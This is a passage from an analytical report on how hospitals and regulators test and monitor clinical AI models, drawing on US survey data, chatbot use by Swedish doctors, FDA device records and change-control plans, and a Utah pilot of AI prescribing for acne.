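| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals remain, so very few said they evaluated none of their models. Far more didn't know, even though hospitals had chosen respondents for their knowledge of the hospital's IT. Three-quarters of hospitals held more than one party accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Sharing accountability could mean that models are checked carefully, or that each party assumes another is doing the checking.

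These figures often look worse in later accounts. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that Paige Nong and colleagues found from the 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those percentages almost certainly count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues give the same 44% for hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, but 73% for hospitals that tested at least some.

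*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after implementation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites this figure as evidence of systemic failure. The review leaves out hospitals that monitored only some of their models. Including them would bring the total to 79%.

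A more serious weakness is that hospitals reported whether an evaluation used local data, but not who carried it out, which makes the survey results look too favourable. A hospital could truthfully report an evaluation if a vendor had tested its own model on the hospital's records, using the vendor's definition of the outcome, and sent back an AUROC. After the experience with Epic's first sepsis model, a buyer should want to know whether such a test counted predictions made after treatment had begun. The answers also don't distinguish a year-long silent trial from a single calculation on old records, or show whether a bad result led anyone to switch a model off.

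More detailed studies suggest that many of the evaluations are superficial. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports interviews with 16 radiologists, few of whom had robust monitoring. They mostly relied on manual methods, such as periodically reviewing past cases. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days, and only 29% had enforced policies for inventorying AI tools and tracing their origins. Hospitals without an inventory can hardly know whether they have tested most of their models.

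### Independent hospitals and large systems

Testing is much less common where resources are scarce. The table gives Chang and colleagues' figures for the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their predictive models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
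| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew between 2023 and 2024. Testing rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, so the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures are the least likely to check them. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested several reasons why hospitals don't test, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires testing.

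Patients at independent hospitals are less exposed than these percentages suggest, because only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members. Multiplying each rate of use by the share of users that could not say they had tested most of their models for accuracy gives similar figures for both groups, 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members.

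The figures for system members may also be too high, because a hospital can count a test done anywhere in its system. At Mass General Brigham, two small rural hospitals accounted for 102 of 5,832 sepsis cases. If the model had missed all 102, system-wide sensitivity would have fallen by less than two percentage points. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported testing for accuracy, 83% testing for bias and 81% monitoring. Such similar figures suggest that a few chains gave one answer for all their hospitals.

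Cytel's *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals* (2026) summarises research by Yeon-Mi Hwang and colleagues on more than 3,500 hospitals. Hospitals in areas short of health workers were less likely to use predictive AI, and the strongest predictor of adoption was how well a hospital could exchange data with others. A hospital that can't exchange data easily would also find it hard to pool cases with nearby hospitals to test a model.

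The latest national survey, from 2025, had replies from 2,351 hospitals, a response rate of 55%. The share of hospitals that reported using generative AI, which produces text or other content, rose from 32% to 77% in a year (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73%. A third used AI to summarise charts for handovers between nurses.

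Richwine and colleagues, who measured adoption but not testing, found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment, but no less likely to use generative AI. Generative tools have therefore spread readily to hospitals that often struggle to test the models they already had. Errors in generated text are also harder to count than wrong risk scores, because someone has to compare each summary with the chart.

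### Chatbots at work before validation

Clinicians can also start using AI without their hospital's involvement. A doctor who uses a general-purpose chatbot on a personal phone for clinical work is using a model before anyone has validated it for that work or connected it to the hospital's systems. Validation, which usually comes before use, then happens later, if at all.

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, came across doctors' use of unapproved AI by accident. In December 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 357 doctors, 64% of those invited, about how AI had changed their work. Many written answers described tools that no health organisation had bought or approved, mainly ChatGPT, which doctors used through personal accounts on their own devices. Doctors used it for possible diagnoses in rare cases, second opinions and help with letters to patients.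 Some said it made up for gaps in official systems or gave them knowledge that was otherwise hard to find.

The Swedish survey can't show how common this is, because it included only doctors who already used AI. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 UK doctors in which 20% used generative AI in their practice. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of the 1,692 doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI of some kind. That figure includes tools supplied by employers, so it doesn't measure how many doctors consult a chatbot about patients.

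When a doctor uses a chatbot without going through the hospital, the hospital doesn't test it and has no log of the question, the answer or the model version, so it can't investigate an error. The doctor may also have sent confidential data to an outside company. If the chatbot's advice changes treatment, the hospital's records won't show that AI influenced the outcome, which makes it harder to judge or retrain the hospital's other models.

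Petersson and colleagues argue against relying on a ban alone, since the tools meet needs that official systems don't. Their argument is persuasive because a ban wouldn't remove the reason doctors use the tools and could make them less willing to report mistakes. Providing an approved chatbot that keeps logs would at least let a hospital begin the testing that should have been done before doctors started using these tools.

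### What device files contain

The regulator's public files on software that counts as a medical device are often sparse, although they should be a better guide than surveys. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024, cited by Rosenthal and colleagues) examined 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%).

Companies can keep results confidential, so the maker of a device with no public study may still have tested it, but hospitals can't use results they can't see. For the other 57%, clinical validation could mean just a retrospective test on past patients. Only 22 of the 521 devices had been through a randomised trial.

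Recalls give a rough idea of what goes wrong after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement. A silent trial might find faults that appear this early. However, many AI devices are whole scanners, so some recalls had nothing to do with the model.

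The number of recalls is a poor measure of how often models fail, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault. People notice immediately when a scanner stops working, but if software starts missing one cancer in ten instead of one in twenty, each miss looks like an isolated error, and only a comparison of many cases would reveal the change.

Reports of individual incidents also leave out important information. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the incidents (25%), but another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. Reports would be more useful if they included the software version, the software's inputs and what the clinician did. A hospital can supply these details only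 if it keeps records of them.

Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, giving US clinicians another place to report problems. Such a network can collect reports of errors by software that the FDA never reviewed, but it will miss errors that nobody recognises.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

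Device law developed around products that stay the same, so a maker that significantly changes an authorised device usually needs a new FDA submission, which discourages useful updates. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker make the changes it specifies without a new submission.

A plan has three parts, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells the hypothetical ward alert and wants permission to retrain it on the same inputs. Its plan might require a test on at least 100 deteriorations at hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version would have to match the old one's AUROC, keep positive predictive value above 25% and then run silently for two months. If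 it passed, the company could release it and tell customers what had changed; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. Extending the alert to children, or adding nurses' written notes as an input, would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

One example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse or other operator how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law changed, and later noted that its maker had used such a plan to allow for future modifications. The task suits this approach because an expert can judge the quality of an image immediately, and the software doesn't alter the heart itself.

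A model that warns of a preventable event is harder to update under a plan. If the plan recalibrates the model to recorded outcomes, an alert that prevents many of the events it predicts could stop firing, as in the earlier example. The maker would have followed its authorised plan exactly, and the new version would pass a calibration test on the same records. A sound plan for such a model must therefore state how it will account for treatment.

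The version an update is compared with also matters. If each update may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Requiring every version to match the original as well as its predecessor would prevent this.

### Rules in the US, the EU and the UK

In the US, most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a clinical trial. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions and lets them review the basis for its advice is not legally a device. Once a device is on sale, its maker has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports are a much weaker safeguard than regularly measuring the device's accuracy.

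Separate federal rules cover the companies that supply electronic health records. A Biden administration rule required certified suppliers to give users a "model card" with information for evaluating AI tools. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. If it is removed, small hospitals would lose information that they would struggle to produce themselves.

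The EU requires software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment to pass a conformity assessment before clinical use. As Petersson and colleagues explain, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have not passed one, so using them for clinical decisions is unauthorised, regardless of the hospital's own view. Using one for administrative work can be legal. Makers must also keep collecting and reviewing safety data after a device goes on sale, and the outside body that certified the device must assess any substantial changes to it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added further duties for many AI devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

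In Great Britain, a device needs either the UK's own mark or the EU's CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules for monitoring devices after sale, including faster reporting of serious incidents. A significant change to a certified device can require a new assessment, as in the EU.

*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers and 19 official documents and found that regulators differ widely in the evidence they expect. Accounts of the rules go out of date quickly, and this one describes the FDA's Software Precertification Program as current, although that pilot ended in 2022.

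Device law in all three places applies mainly to manufacturers. A manufacturer can show that its software worked in the hospitals it studied, but it can't guarantee that another hospital's blood results will arrive on time or that nurses there will respond to the alert. Local testing therefore depends largely on each hospital's decision, and the US surveys suggest that these decisions are uneven.

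### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A regulator can also allow a system to be used under close supervision, then relax that supervision in steps. Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an AI system from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

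| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

As in a silent trial, a wrong decision in the first step should not reach a patient, but here the physician sees the AI's choice. After approving dozens of sensible prescriptions, the physician may begin to accept them too easily. Having the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer would be a better test, but it would take longer.

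The number of prescriptions reviewed at each step limits how rare an error the physician can expect to find. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

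Timing is also a problem, because acne treatments applied to the skin often take two or three months to work. If the service took on 50 patients a week, it would reach its 500th in ten weeks, before anyone knew whether many of the earlier patients had improved. The reviews could show that the prescriptions were reasonable, but not yet that they helped. It would be safer to make each step depend on an agreed error rate and follow-up of earlier patients, as well as the number treated.

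Weekly samples are best at catching common errors. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have an 18% chance of finding at least one error in any given week and would need about 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance. The system should therefore return to closer review after a software change, since a new fault could affect hundreds of patients before it appeared in a sample.
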